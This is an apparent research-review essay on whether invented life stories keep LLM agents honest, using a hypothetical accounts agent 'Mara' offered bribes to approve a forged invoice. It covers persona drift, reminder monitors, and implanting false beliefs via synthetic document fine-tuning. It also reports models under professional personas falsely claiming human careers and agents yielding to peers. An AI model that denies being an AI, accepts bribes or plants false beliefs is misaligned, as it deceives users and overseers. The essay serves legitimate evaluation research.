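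In an early example, a persona's behaviour looks very much like a script. *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of $10 and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A persona prompted to be fair refused everything from $0 to $4, accepted an equal split only 40% of the time, refused $6 to $9 and always accepted $10. Someone devoted to fairness might refuse a lopsided offer even in their own favour, but would be unlikely to accept the most lopsided one.

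Agents with richer descriptions and newer models responded more sensibly to changes in the offer. In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) built 1,000 agents from the measured traits of real people, including altruism, patience and dislike of inequality. Without these traits, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted nearly any offer above 20 coins out of 100, but with them, acceptance rose gradually as the offer approached 50, as it does among people.

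That slope shows that the size of the offer mattered, but it describes the population rather than individual agents. With the randomness setting at zero, each agent would in principle always give the same answer to the same offer. A thousand agents with different cut-offs would produce a smooth curve even if each one switched its answer abruptly at its own cut-off. The traits also include attitudes to unequal shares, which come close to describing the behaviour being tested.

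*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing a full range of prices. The study gave 4,068 agents the age, gender and five psychological scores of real participants. Each agent watched one player split 30 points with another and could wipe out the splitter's earnings at a price of 0 to 9 of its own 10 points. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The agents' punishment jumped when the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14 and then stayed high, and the price generally affected their decisions less than it affected people's.

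Liu and colleagues also estimated how far the price pushed each group towards or away from punishing. A negative figure means that a higher price discouraged it:

| Group | Effect of price |
|---|---|
| People | −0.286 |
| o3-mini | −0.229 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.182 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.091 |
| GPT-3.5 | +0.142 |

GPT-3.5 punished more when it had to pay more to do so, which is hard to attribute to any value. The two models trained to reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, behaved most like people. This suggests that insensitivity to the price of punishment is partly a weakness of older models rather than inherent to personas.

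The experiment may also have exaggerated that insensitivity, because the agents had to rate their own emotions before each choice. In a second experiment without the ratings, they punished less and responded more to the price. Asking an agent how it feels about an injustice seems to push it towards acting outraged, much as a questionnaire about flattery changed how much models flattered.

### A rising bribe for Mara

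A developer could apply the same idea to Mara. In the test, a supplier submits a false invoice and offers her agent money to approve it, starting at £10 and multiplying the offer by ten at each step. The developer runs each step many times, always in a fresh conversation, and counts how often the agent reports the invoice. The figures below are invented to show what different results would mean.

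Let b be the number of steps above £10. A simple model of the agent's choice is

log odds of reporting = v − c·b

where v is how strongly the agent leans towards reporting when the bribe is trivial and c is how much each further step weakens that. Suppose that v is 1 and c is 0.8 with the control story. If Mara's story supplies only a style, neither number changes. A rigid script gives a high v and a c of zero, so the bribe makes no difference. A weighed value might raise v to 3 and leave c at 0.8.

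| Bribe | Control story | Mara: style only | Mara: rigid script | Mara: weighed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 73% | 73% | 98% | 95% |
| £100 | 55% | 55% | 98% | 90% |
| £1,000 | 35% | 35% | 98% | 80% |
| £10,000 | 20% | 20% | 98% | 65% |
| £100,000 | 10% | 10% | 98% | 45% |
| £1 million | 5% | 5% | 98% | 27% |

The agent is equally likely to report or approve the invoice when the bribe is v/c steps above £10. That is about £180 with the control story and about £56,000 with the weighed value, so in this example the story raises the bribe needed to corrupt the agent roughly 300-fold. A test with a £10 bribe would have shown a difference of only 22 percentage points, compared with 45 at £1,000 and £10,000, so an experiment that tries only one amount can easily miss most of the effect.

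A flat line would still be ambiguous, because a person of firm principle would also produce one. The experimenter would have to vary something that ought to matter to an honest auditor. The evidence against the invoice could range from a smudged date to a signed confession, or reporting it today could delay the wages of 200 warehouse staff while reporting it tomorrow would do just as well. Someone who can't be bought would still hesitate more when the evidence was thin, and might wait a day to protect the wages, whereas an agent following the script "Mara reports fraud" would give the same answer every time.

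A current chat model given the control story may also refuse an obvious bribe, so a subtler temptation might work better, such as a growing bonus for clearing all the invoices by Friday.

No published study appears to have run a schedule like this on agents with invented life stories. Liu and colleagues' experiment had ten prices and detailed personas, but it used psychological scores instead of a life history and had no control character with different values. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) shows that the method is feasible. It offered six models between €0.10 and €1,000 to put up with waiting, walking, hunger or pain, and fitted the same kind of curve to find the price at which each model switched. However, it measured the models' own trade-offs, not those of an assigned character.

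### When the size of the number matters

Raising a bribe from £10 to £1 million changes both the incentive and how the number looks on the page. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, found that the number's appearance can matter a great deal. They used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do. They multiplied all the penalties by the same factor, from 0.01 to 1,000, which keeps their relative sizes and so leaves the choice unchanged. Yet Grok 4.20 cooperated 27% of the time at one scale and 91% at another.

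The effect of the persona also depended on the scale. The agents received either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more when called selfish. At larger scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead cooperated more when called cooperative, by 21 and 22 percentage points. GPT-5.4 Nano showed no clear difference, while Qwen3-235B and Grok still cooperated more when called selfish, by 68 and 30 points.

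Han, Huynh and colleagues don't claim to know why. One possibility is that, because the game is set in a criminal interrogation, a "cooperative" suspect could mean one who helps the police. If so, the persona was influencing the choice, but with a different meaning from the one the researchers intended. A life story has an advantage here because it can give a trait a more specific meaning. Mara's story shows what her honesty consists of and whom it protects, but tests of one-word personas can't show whether that makes her agent steadier.

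The instability varies by model. In dictator games with different amounts and units, *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) found that DeepSeek and Claude were mostly stable, while other models were much more erratic. Anyone testing Mara should still offer some of the bribes in a second unit, such as 100,000 pence in place of £1,000. If the smallest bribe she accepts is worth more or less in pence than in pounds, the agent is responding to the digits.

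### Stakes that exist only in text

Mara's agent will never receive the £56,000, and none of the agents in these games could spend what they won. Even so, the best recent models can follow such stakes very closely, which weakens the objection that indifference to imaginary money reveals nothing about values. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), agents chose whether to make a query that helped their team but had a private cost. Nemotron-3 Ultra made the query in 0 of 405 cases just below the point where it became worthwhile for the individual agent, and in 404 of 405 just above it. GPT-5.6 Sol switched almost as sharply at the same point, but Fable 5 stopped making queries well before the point where a coordinated team was predicted to stop.

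That precision makes it risky to apply the results of Manoranjan and Gaikwad to current systems. Their largest model had 32 billion weights, and two of their four models never reached the selfish equilibrium even when told to use the payoffs. A model that calculates as exactly as Nemotron might abandon a two-sentence persona as soon as it became unprofitable. Such a model would also make a life story's influence easier to measure, because any shift away from the calculated switching point would be easy to see.

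The games are also short. The four stakeholders met once, and the longest game here lasted ten rounds. A supplier who wants a false invoice approved can come back every month with a slightly better offer, and by the later offers Mara's agent may have processed hundreds of pages of other work since it read the story of why she refused.

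## How an assigned character fades in long interactions

Mara's story can stay at the top of an agent's context window while a month of invoices accumulates below it. The story may affect what the agent does less and less, even though its words don't change. Researchers call this gradual loss of an assigned character persona drift. Most have studied it with short descriptions or famous fictional characters, and have scored what models say more often than what they do.

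### Eight rounds between two chatbots

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure the problem in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each under its own system prompt. One might be told to be joyful and the other to reply only in French. To test the second copy at round five, they replaced its partner's fifth message in the transcript with a test question, such as what a tourist should do in London, and had the second copy answer again. They kept this answer out of the conversation, so the test couldn't affect later rounds. A short program then scored the answer from 0 to 1, in this case by the probability that it was in French.

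Across 200 such conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own instructions and began to follow its partner's. That model is very old, and only one of the study's five categories of prompt concerned the chatbot's character. The others covered languages, answer formats, multiple-choice responses and memorized facts. A chatbot's lapse from French into English is a change of style, and only weak evidence about whether its values would change.

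Li and colleagues suggested that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier tokens in its window as it picks the next one. The weights add up to 1, so the system prompt's share at token t is

π(t) = α(t,1) + α(t,2) + … + α(t,s)

where s is the number of tokens in the system prompt and α(t,i) is the weight on token i. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 100-token prompt would get 10% of it after 1,000 tokens and 5% after 2,000, with a small loss at every word. In the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the researchers saw a different pattern. The share stayed nearly flat while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between one reply and the next.

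The researchers acknowledge that their evidence shows only that attention decay and drift occur together. A method that boosted attention to the system prompt balanced stability and performance better than two alternatives, which fits their explanation that attention decay causes drift. But extra attention to the instructions might reduce drift even if something else caused it.

### A hundred rounds in character

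When two chatbots talk, it is hard to separate the effect of the conversation's length from the partner's influence. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, avoided this problem by using fixed lists of user messages. They tested seven models, from Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights to Gemini 2.5 Flash, on eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. Each conversation ran for more than 100 rounds. In half of the conversations, the user interviewed the character about its life and tastes, and in the other half, the user made ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon.

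Running a new hundred-round conversation for every test question would have cost far too much, so the researchers used a method called dialogue conditioning. They generated each conversation once and cut it at ten evenly spaced points, including the beginning and the end. In a 99-round conversation, the cuts would come after rounds 0, 11, 22 and so on up to 99. They then asked the same test question at each point. If the answer changes between the first point and the last, the text in between must have caused the change.

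A language model acting as judge scored how well each reply matched the character's background and way of speaking, and whether it stayed in character. All three scores fell as the conversations went on, and they fell faster when the user asked for help with tasks such as finding recipes or planning holidays. Larger models lost less, but even the largest lost a significant amount. Every conversation fitted inside its model's context window, so the description of the character was available throughout, and no user argued with the character or asked it to stop.

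That result is discouraging for an accounts agent, which mostly does tasks and will rarely be asked about its past. It is less clear how far the result applies to an invented person. A model's training data includes a lot about HAL 9000, so a few words may be enough to restore the character, while Mara exists only in the prompt. But ten pages about Mara's life would give the model much more to work from than a short character description.

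### The character gives way to the default

As the characters faded, the models' Big Five traits, scored from interviews, moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model with no persona. Word patterns typical of the character also became rarer during a conversation, while those typical of the default assistant became more common. For Gemini, "Magnificent" was typical of Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, and "As an AI" was typical of the default. By the final round, a search found 41% fewer patterns that distinguished the character's answers from the default's.

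Refusals provide some evidence about conduct. At the start, models playing a character answered harmful questions more often than the default assistant did. When asked how to kill someone as painfully as possible, Gemma playing Lestat initially described where to strike, but after 102 rounds it refused. The drift had therefore changed which requests the model answered, in a direction most developers would welcome.

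In the interview conversations, characters also became more likely to refuse harmless requests. This doesn't fit a simple return to the default, because they had refused such requests more often than the default from the start. When playing Mary Sibley, a character from a television drama about witches, Gemma at first explained how to stage a massacre for a TV show, but after 102 rounds it refused.

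If characters drift towards the default, those that already resemble it should drift least. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) give some support for this in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. They studied simulated students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and left out students with mild or no symptoms because earlier work had found negligible drift in them.

Mara resembles the default character in honesty, the trait that matters most here, so it would be hard to tell if she were fading. Her agent might report almost as many frauds after a month as on its first day, but if an agent with the control story reports just as many, Mara's story no longer has an effect. The experimenter therefore has to keep comparing the two agents throughout the month. Fading would be easier to detect in a dishonest character, because its agent should become noticeably more honest over the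 month.

### Where models settle when they talk to each other

The default differs from one model to another. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, between copies of one model and between different models. They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Conversations between copies started in a shared region and then separated, as each model tended towards its own region. The same thing happened when they removed the opposing roles and told both copies to discuss the topic.

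Their main score for how separate these regions are is less informative than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of the first model's. That average can be broken down as

average squared distance = spread of A + spread of B + (distance between centres)²

so the score can never be below 1, and two identical regions would score 2. The reported scores run from 1.50 to 4.08, and half of them are below 2. Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation, which it isn't.

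The models' habits are better evidence. A judge model rated how much each model commented on the conversation itself, and Claude Haiku scored 0.331, compared with 0.116 for the next model. Other models did this more when they debated Claude Haiku than when they debated copies of themselves. Claude Haiku also moved less toward its partners than GPT-4.1 nano did. They averaged 0.27 and 0.67 on a scale where 0 means a model ends where it would have with a copy of itself, and 1 means it ends where its partner would have with a copy of itself.

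Models didn't always keep to the side they were assigned in a debate. On a questionnaire after each turn, GPT models told to oppose a proposal became more supportive of it, while Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout. Grok's replies still grew more like its partners', so a model's style can drift without its position changing. Ko and Geiping connect their results to earlier work on an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activity along which the model drifts during long conversations. None of the debaters had a life story, but the results suggest that Mara could fade into a different agent on each model, and that a supplier's agent could influence hers.

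Some of the apparent fading may come from agents confusing their own role with their partner's. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, simulated conversations between clients and an adviser and counted those with "echoing", in which one agent starts to talk as if it had the other's role. When the agents received an ordinary transcript as their history, human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of sampled conversations, depending on the pair of models. Without retraining the models, Luo and Laban then relabelled the transcript for each agent, marking its own lines as "self" and the other's as "partner". The annotators found no echoing in those conversations.

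### What a question about the character can miss

Luo and Laban measured drift by asking the client the same questions before a conversation and at intervals during it. The questions covered its concerns, emotions and motivation. If E(A₀) is the embedding of the first answer and E(Aₜ) that of the answer at turn t, then

drift = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

Drift is zero when the two embeddings point in the same direction, because their cosine is then 1. For GPT-4o-mini, relabelling the transcript reduced drift by 0.024 to 0.042 on the three kinds of question. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it made no reliable difference to answers about motivation.

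This method is cheap and needs no human judges, but it could easily miss a change in what an agent would do. "I would report this invoice" and "I would not report this invoice" differ by one word, so their embeddings may be close. Two sincere refusals worded differently could be further apart. The questions also ask how the client feels, and an agent can keep describing Mara's worries about fraud while approving a fraudulent invoice.

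Asking a model about its assigned character may also restore that character. Leins and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models kept answering direct questions in line with their persona while their unprompted behaviour drifted away from it. The questionnaires about flattery similarly influenced behaviour. Keeping the answers out of the transcript prevents them from affecting later rounds, but a question can still influence its own answer.

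Consistency with earlier statements is also an unreliable measure of whether a model has kept its assigned character, because a model can tell a coherent story from start to finish without staying in that character. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used a judge model to check each line of a conversation against the persona's description and separately against everything the persona had already said. In open-ended conversation, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama scored 0.992 for agreement with its own earlier lines but only 0.619 for agreement with the description.

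A better test for Mara would use dialogue conditioning without the questions. The experimenter would record one long run of accounts work, cut it at ten points, and insert the same forged invoice after each cut as the next item in the queue. The request would not mention honesty or Mara. Scoring each reply's wording separately from its decision would show whether the character faded first from the wording or from the decisions.

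### Reminders

If the character fades because its description is far back in the context window, a developer can repeat the description. Leins and colleagues tested this in 1,200 conversations with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which are much newer than those in most drift studies. Each model played a student with moderate or severe ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 of them by the student. After every four turns, four judge models that hadn't seen the persona rated the latest exchange on 18 symptoms, for a total between 0 and 54.

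Some students received no reminder. Others got either a two-sentence note to remember their persona or the whole description again. The researchers sent these at fixed points or only when the symptoms had changed by more than a set amount. In another condition, a monitoring model compared the student's recent symptoms with those at the start and wrote a short instruction about whatever had changed. The last column below shows how much more slowly symptoms declined than without reminders, counting only the part of the conversation in which reminders could have an effect.

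| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short note, fixed points | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short note, after detected drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed points | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, after detected drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, after detected drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

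Without reminders, the simulated students lost nearly three-quarters of their observable symptoms in 14 replies. Some of that decline may reflect how conversations normally go, since a real student might mention the difficult parts of the day first and then move on. The study had no human students for comparison. But the groups with reminders had the same kind of conversation and declined more slowly, so the normal course of a conversation can't explain the whole decline.

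Reminders triggered by signs of drift worked no better overall than reminders on a fixed schedule. The monitor reacts only after the character has slipped, and the triggered reminders came at least as often as the scheduled ones. The student also saw each reminder for only one reply. On the fixed schedule, symptoms held roughly steady across intervals that contained a reminder but fell by about five points across those that didn't. The five-point drop includes the early decline before the first reminder, so it somewhat exaggerates the contrast.

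The 87% also needs some qualification. Much of the decline happened before the first instruction could arrive, so the decline over the whole conversation shrank by about 61%, from 19.9 points to 7.7. The monitor also had an advantage over the other reminders because it worked from the same 18 symptoms that the judges were scoring.

An equivalent instruction for Mara, such as "You have approved two invoices without checking the deliveries, so check the next one," would probably work. But a monitor that can write that sentence has already noticed the suspicious invoices, so the agent's honesty would depend more on the monitor than on the story. Repeating the life story avoids this problem, but an 8,000-word interview repeated every few replies would soon fill much of the context window. A developer would have to use a summary instead, which may leave out the episodes that influence choices.

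### Training a model to stay in character

Training can make a model stay in character more consistently, with less need for reminders. Abdulhai and colleagues started from the problem that simulated patients who were depressed at the start of a therapy session became cheerful a few turns later. They used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's replies and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The judge scored each line on whether it matched the persona's description.

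The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B separately for each of three roles. Agreement with the description rose by 37.6% for patients, 20.6% for students with a particular learning style and 58.5% for partners in open-ended conversation. The last group is the most relevant here because its personas included a few sentences of life story. The scores stayed high in conversations of up to 60 turns. They trained the model on the same measure they used to report its success, which normally inflates the results, but human raters also found the trained model more consistent.

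The judge reads lines of dialogue. If Mara's agent wrote "Approved, thanks for sending this over", the judge would flag the line only if it could detect that the invoice was false. This kind of training would therefore make an agent sound like Mara for longer, but would affect its decisions only where the judge could detect a bad one.

In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) come closer to testing actions. They fine-tuned three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters on transcripts of public meetings of an American school board, an appeals court and a New Zealand district council. The models then simulated whole meetings, with each agent playing a real participant. A classifier trained on real speech predicted the speaker of each simulated remark, and the researchers compared its accuracy in the first and last tenths of a meeting.

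With prompts alone, accuracy changed by an average of 0.128 between the beginning and end of a simulated meeting. Fine-tuning reduced this change to 0.080, and the fine-tuned models were steadier in 12 of 18 comparisons. Many of their speakers became easier to recognise as the meeting went on. Merrill and Srivastava suggest this happened because the later stages of a meeting look more like the training examples, all of which included earlier dialogue. The agents saw only the most recent 1,024 tokens of discussion, so the experiment barely tests whether a persona drifts when its description shares the context with 100,000 tokens of other text.

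The classifier mainly recognises a way of talking. The study also checked whether the agents voted in line with what they had said in the debate. In four of the six comparisons, the fine-tuned model's votes matched its earlier statements less well than the prompted version's did. For Llama with labelled actions in its transcripts, the match fell from 0.93 to 0.74. These differences are uncertain because there were only three sets of meetings, but they give reason not to treat a consistent way of talking as evidence that an agent will act consistently.

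### When the agent remembers its own work

An agent with a database of synthetic memories might resist drift better, because software keeps copying parts of the character's life back into the context window. Leins and colleagues cite two systems from 2026 in which retrieving information about the persona made role-play more consistent. *Elder-Sim* (2026), a platform for simulating elderly people, uses a similar design to reduce drift. It keeps up to 100 recent turns in a short-term store and holds lasting memories of the person separately, so the agent can retrieve them in later sessions.

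This only helps if the right memory comes up at the right time. *AnnaAgent* (2025), which simulates people attending several counselling sessions, treats spontaneous recall of long-term memories as rare. It therefore tests memory by asking directly about the previous session, for example what the client had found most helpful. Such a question can show that a memory is available, but Mara would need to remember the client she once reported when she sees a forged invoice, without being asked.

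The agent's new memories also compete with its invented ones for retrieval. Suppose the software scores each memory from 0 to 1 for recency, importance and relevance, then retrieves the one with the highest total. When a doubtful invoice arrives, the quarrel with Mara's boss might get 0 for recency, 0.9 for importance and 0.7 for relevance, a total of 1.6. The memory of approving a similar invoice last Tuesday, after a manager explained it, might get 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, a total of 2.1, so the agent would see a precedent for approval instead of the quarrel. These scores are illustrative, but any system that favours recent memories is less likely to retrieve the invented ones, which all date from before the job began.

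Some agents go further and rewrite the character itself. In *AIvilization v0* (2026), a large social simulation, each agent has a profile of its beliefs, values, personality and habits. The profile guides the agent's plans, and their results can change the profile, so tactics that succeed repeatedly may become stable preferences. An accounts agent built this way could clear its queue every day by asking few questions and eventually record speed as one of its values. Its behaviour would then match a profile that no longer described Mara.

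Repeatedly rewriting memories can also make the original experience less useful, according to research cited in *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026), a paper on a system for managing persona agents. The paper also describes a design by other researchers that separates a fast-changing record of events from a slower-changing persona and verifies each update before accepting it. A developer could use that separation to keep Mara's past fixed while the agent remembers its own work.

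Retrieval is therefore a plausible remedy, since it supplies reminders and reminders slow drift, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. The argument for displacement rests on how these systems work, because none of the results above comes from an agent that started with an invented life and then added to it for months.

A developer might not want to prevent every change. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that people revise their beliefs and that rewarding strict consistency may penalise a justified change of view. If ten of a supplier's odd-looking invoices turn out to be genuine, an honest auditor should become less suspicious of the eleventh, but she shouldn't do so because a summary of her life has shrunk from "reported her client and lost her job" to "has experience in auditing". If the agent recorded which event led to each revision, its developer could tell these two cases apart.

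## Whether a model holds to an invented past when challenged

A supplier who wants a forged invoice approved can truthfully tell Mara's agent that it is a language model and that Mara never existed. The supplier can do this even if Mara's character hasn't faded. Her story can give the agent a reason to be honest only if the agent believes the events happened, so it matters how firmly a model holds to something false that a developer has told it.

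The most careful research on this question is about claims about the world, such as the right temperature for baking a cake, not a model's own past. It is still useful here because it distinguishes accepting a claim from repeating it.

### Three measures of belief depth

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) define belief depth as how far an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. They implanted 24 false claims, mostly one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

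They measured generality by checking whether the model used the claim when nobody had mentioned it. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. The budget task tests whether the model infers that hotter ovens may wear out sooner and need more repairs, which it would be unlikely to do if it had only memorised a sentence about cakes.

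Robustness means that the model holds to the claim under scrutiny and contradiction. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text asserting the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns.

The remaining measure looks at activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that gives each statement a score

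s = w·h + b

where h is the list of activations at the end of the statement. Training on statements the model already knows to be true or false sets w and b so that true ones score above zero and false ones below. The researchers then applied the probe to the implanted claim. If 450°F scores as true and 350°F as false, the model represents the falsehood much as it represents its real knowledge.

### Synthetic document fine-tuning compared with prompting

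Synthetic document fine-tuning did best on these measures. It trains a model on invented documents that are all written as if the claim were true. The process starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, including the background and consequences. A language model lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, and generates ideas for specific documents of each kind. It then writes and revises the full documents. The result is about 40,000 documents of roughly 500 tokens each.

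The researchers put the same short tag at the top of every document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these steps, the model kept bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. They then fine-tuned a chat model to predict the text, much as in pre-training, but didn't train it to produce the tag. Using paraphrases of the original description instead of varied documents worked about as well for direct questions but much less well for indirect ones.

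For comparison, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one for each claim. The prompted models also applied the false claims in practical tasks and in reasoning several steps removed from the claims themselves. But they often gave the claims up when challenged, while the fine-tuned models mostly kept them and sometimes tried to persuade the model arguing against them. Fine-tuning was less reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as an inverse cube law of gravity.

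The ordinary probe classified most claims as true, whether they came from a prompt or from fine-tuning, but a stricter probe trained to tell implanted falsehoods from truths detected most of them. It missed only some of the fine-tuned claims, all of them plausible claims about events. Slocum and colleagues point out that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves a claim, since the invented documents had quirks, such as unusually many words expressing surprise.

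Plausibility matters, which is a problem for an invented autobiography. A model could easily believe that an auditor called Mara once lost her job for reporting a client, but the claim that the model is Mara contradicts what it learned about itself in training. So fine-tuning on documents about her might well make the model firmly believe she existed without making it treat her past as its own. The study tested neither claim, and it covered isolated facts rather than values.

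### Training a model to believe its prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning requires a new training run for every claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model, usually Qwen3-8B, to believe whatever claim its prompt contained.

An ordinary model that goes along with a false claim in its prompt almost always cites the prompt as the source, with phrases like "the provided facts state". The researchers' belief rate counts an answer only if it uses the claim and neither the answer nor the reasoning before it cites the prompt. This is a strict standard for most claims, because an accountant who says "according to the ledger" may well believe the ledger. It seems about right for a life story, since people who have lost a job don't cite a document to establish it.

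The researchers had language models write about 10,000 false claims and a set of documents for each. Every training example put a claim in a special tag in the prompt, followed by a document written as if the claim were true. On simple questions about unseen claims from the same generator as the training claims, the belief rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after 100 training claims and 0.86 after 10,000. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate reached only about 0.6 after 4,000 training claims.

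Push-back from users was harder for the models to withstand. A user first told the model that reliable sources contradicted its false claim, then that authoritative references stated the opposite. The original model held to the claim in 0.6% of conversations and the trained model in 47%. Models fine-tuned on one claim at a time held to it more often.

Further training rewarded the model for using a claim without mentioning the prompt, which raised the 47% to 55%. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this reward was nearly the same as their main measure of belief, so a high score afterwards is harder to trust. The model could have learned only to stop mentioning the prompt. A developer who trained Mara's agent never to admit that she is invented would have the same problem. The agent would pass any interview about her past, but the developer would learn nothing more from this about how it handles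 invoices.

Partly for this reason, the researchers also used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's activations at an intermediate layer into the words they make it more likely to produce. They counted how many of the ten most prominent words were words like "false" or "mistaken". Just after the original model read a claim in the tag, the average was 0.53 for false claims and 0.007 for true ones. After the document training but before any rewards, it was about 0.01 for both. The trained model therefore wasn't obviously registering the false claims as false while acting as if they were true.

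Two findings make it doubtful that the method would work for Mara. After training, a larger model with 27 billion weights went along with about 90% of unseen claims, but the rate was 20% or less when counting only answers that didn't mention the prompt, so most of its apparent belief was compliance with the tag. The researchers also don't claim that the model believes statements about its own situation, which make up almost all of an autobiography, because behaviour alone couldn't distinguish believing such a statement from going along with it.

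### A past of the model's own

Nobody seems to have given a model an invented personal memory and then measured how well the memory holds up when contradicted. The closest test of a false past is *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025). Diep told 16 open-weight models that they were experienced professionals, such as a neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience, and then asked four questions about their expertise, beginning with how they had acquired their knowledge.

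The models acknowledged being AI in over 99% of answers when they had no persona or a standard AI assistant persona, but in 36% when they had a professional persona. Among the professional personas, the rate was 60% for a financial adviser and 24% for a neurosurgeon. Some models with professional personas described medical schools and surgical residencies they had never attended.

In a second experiment with the neurosurgeon, adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised disclosure from 23% to 67%. One sentence would be unlikely to have that effect if the models had firmly believed in their careers. Most were probably playing the part they had been given, although the instruction also hints at the answer the developer wants.

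A more general instruction, "Always prioritize honesty", raised disclosure only to 26%. That is a bad sign for the Mara agent, whose story is meant to make it honest in general. The agent could be scrupulous about invoices and still tell a colleague about Mara's sacking as if it had really happened. However, none of the four questions asked directly whether the model was an AI, and a direct question might have produced more admissions.

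Asking the agent whether it would still report fraud if its past were invented would tell us little about what it would do. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' predictions of their own conduct are biased in their favour, mostly describe AI assistants in general, and reveal little about the particular model.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, studied beliefs about the self without an invented past. They fine-tuned ten models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, all written to reflect a single belief, such as that the speaker was incapable. They automatically screened out replies containing biographical details. They then gave the models a questionnaire that included topics absent from the reactions, such as how the speaker copes with problems and explains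 events. On those topics, the models chose the answer that fitted the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before fine-tuning.

The belief also affected the models' behaviour. On factual questions that both versions could answer, models trained to believe they were incapable said "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained to believe they were capable. When the researchers removed the training prompt or replaced it with one for a helpful assistant, 44–88% of the shift in questionnaire responses remained. Stating the belief in a prompt, without training, reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. Wu and colleagues didn't test the models in long conversations or with evidence against the belief, so it isn't known how firmly the models held it.

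Their result does weaken the assumption that a value needs a remembered event to support it. These models acted on a view of themselves without any account of how they had acquired it. Describing how Mara usually reacts to a doubtful invoice might therefore do more to keep her agent honest than the story of her dismissal, and a supplier would find it harder to refute.

### Pressure from colleagues and users

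A challenge often contains no good argument. According to research cited in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), models abandon correct answers when a debate partner challenges them with invalid arguments. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites studies in which capable peers, or users who seemed to be experts, overrode an agent's correct reasoning. A supplier who claims to be a forensic accountant might therefore be more likely to sway Mara's agent than one who offers a bribe.

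Assigning an agent a character doesn't reliably keep it from yielding when challenged. *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Razan Baltaji and colleagues as evidence that personas are unstable when several agents interact. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), agents running on a very small Llama model debated under a neutral moderator without being told to reach agreement. After three rounds, the similarity of their final positions averaged 0.88, although this measure, like the drift scores based on embeddings, may count opposite positions as similar. The personas still gave the agents stable "cognitive profiles", so an agent may keep its manner of thinking while giving up its position.

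In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) examined what happens inside an agent that gives in to its peers. They gave the agents no personas and asked them questions with an unstated middle step, such as which city is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. After the agent answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer. Qwen3.5-4B switched to it in 8% of cases, Gemma in 25%, Qwen3.6-27B in 39% and Llama-3.1-8B in 90%.

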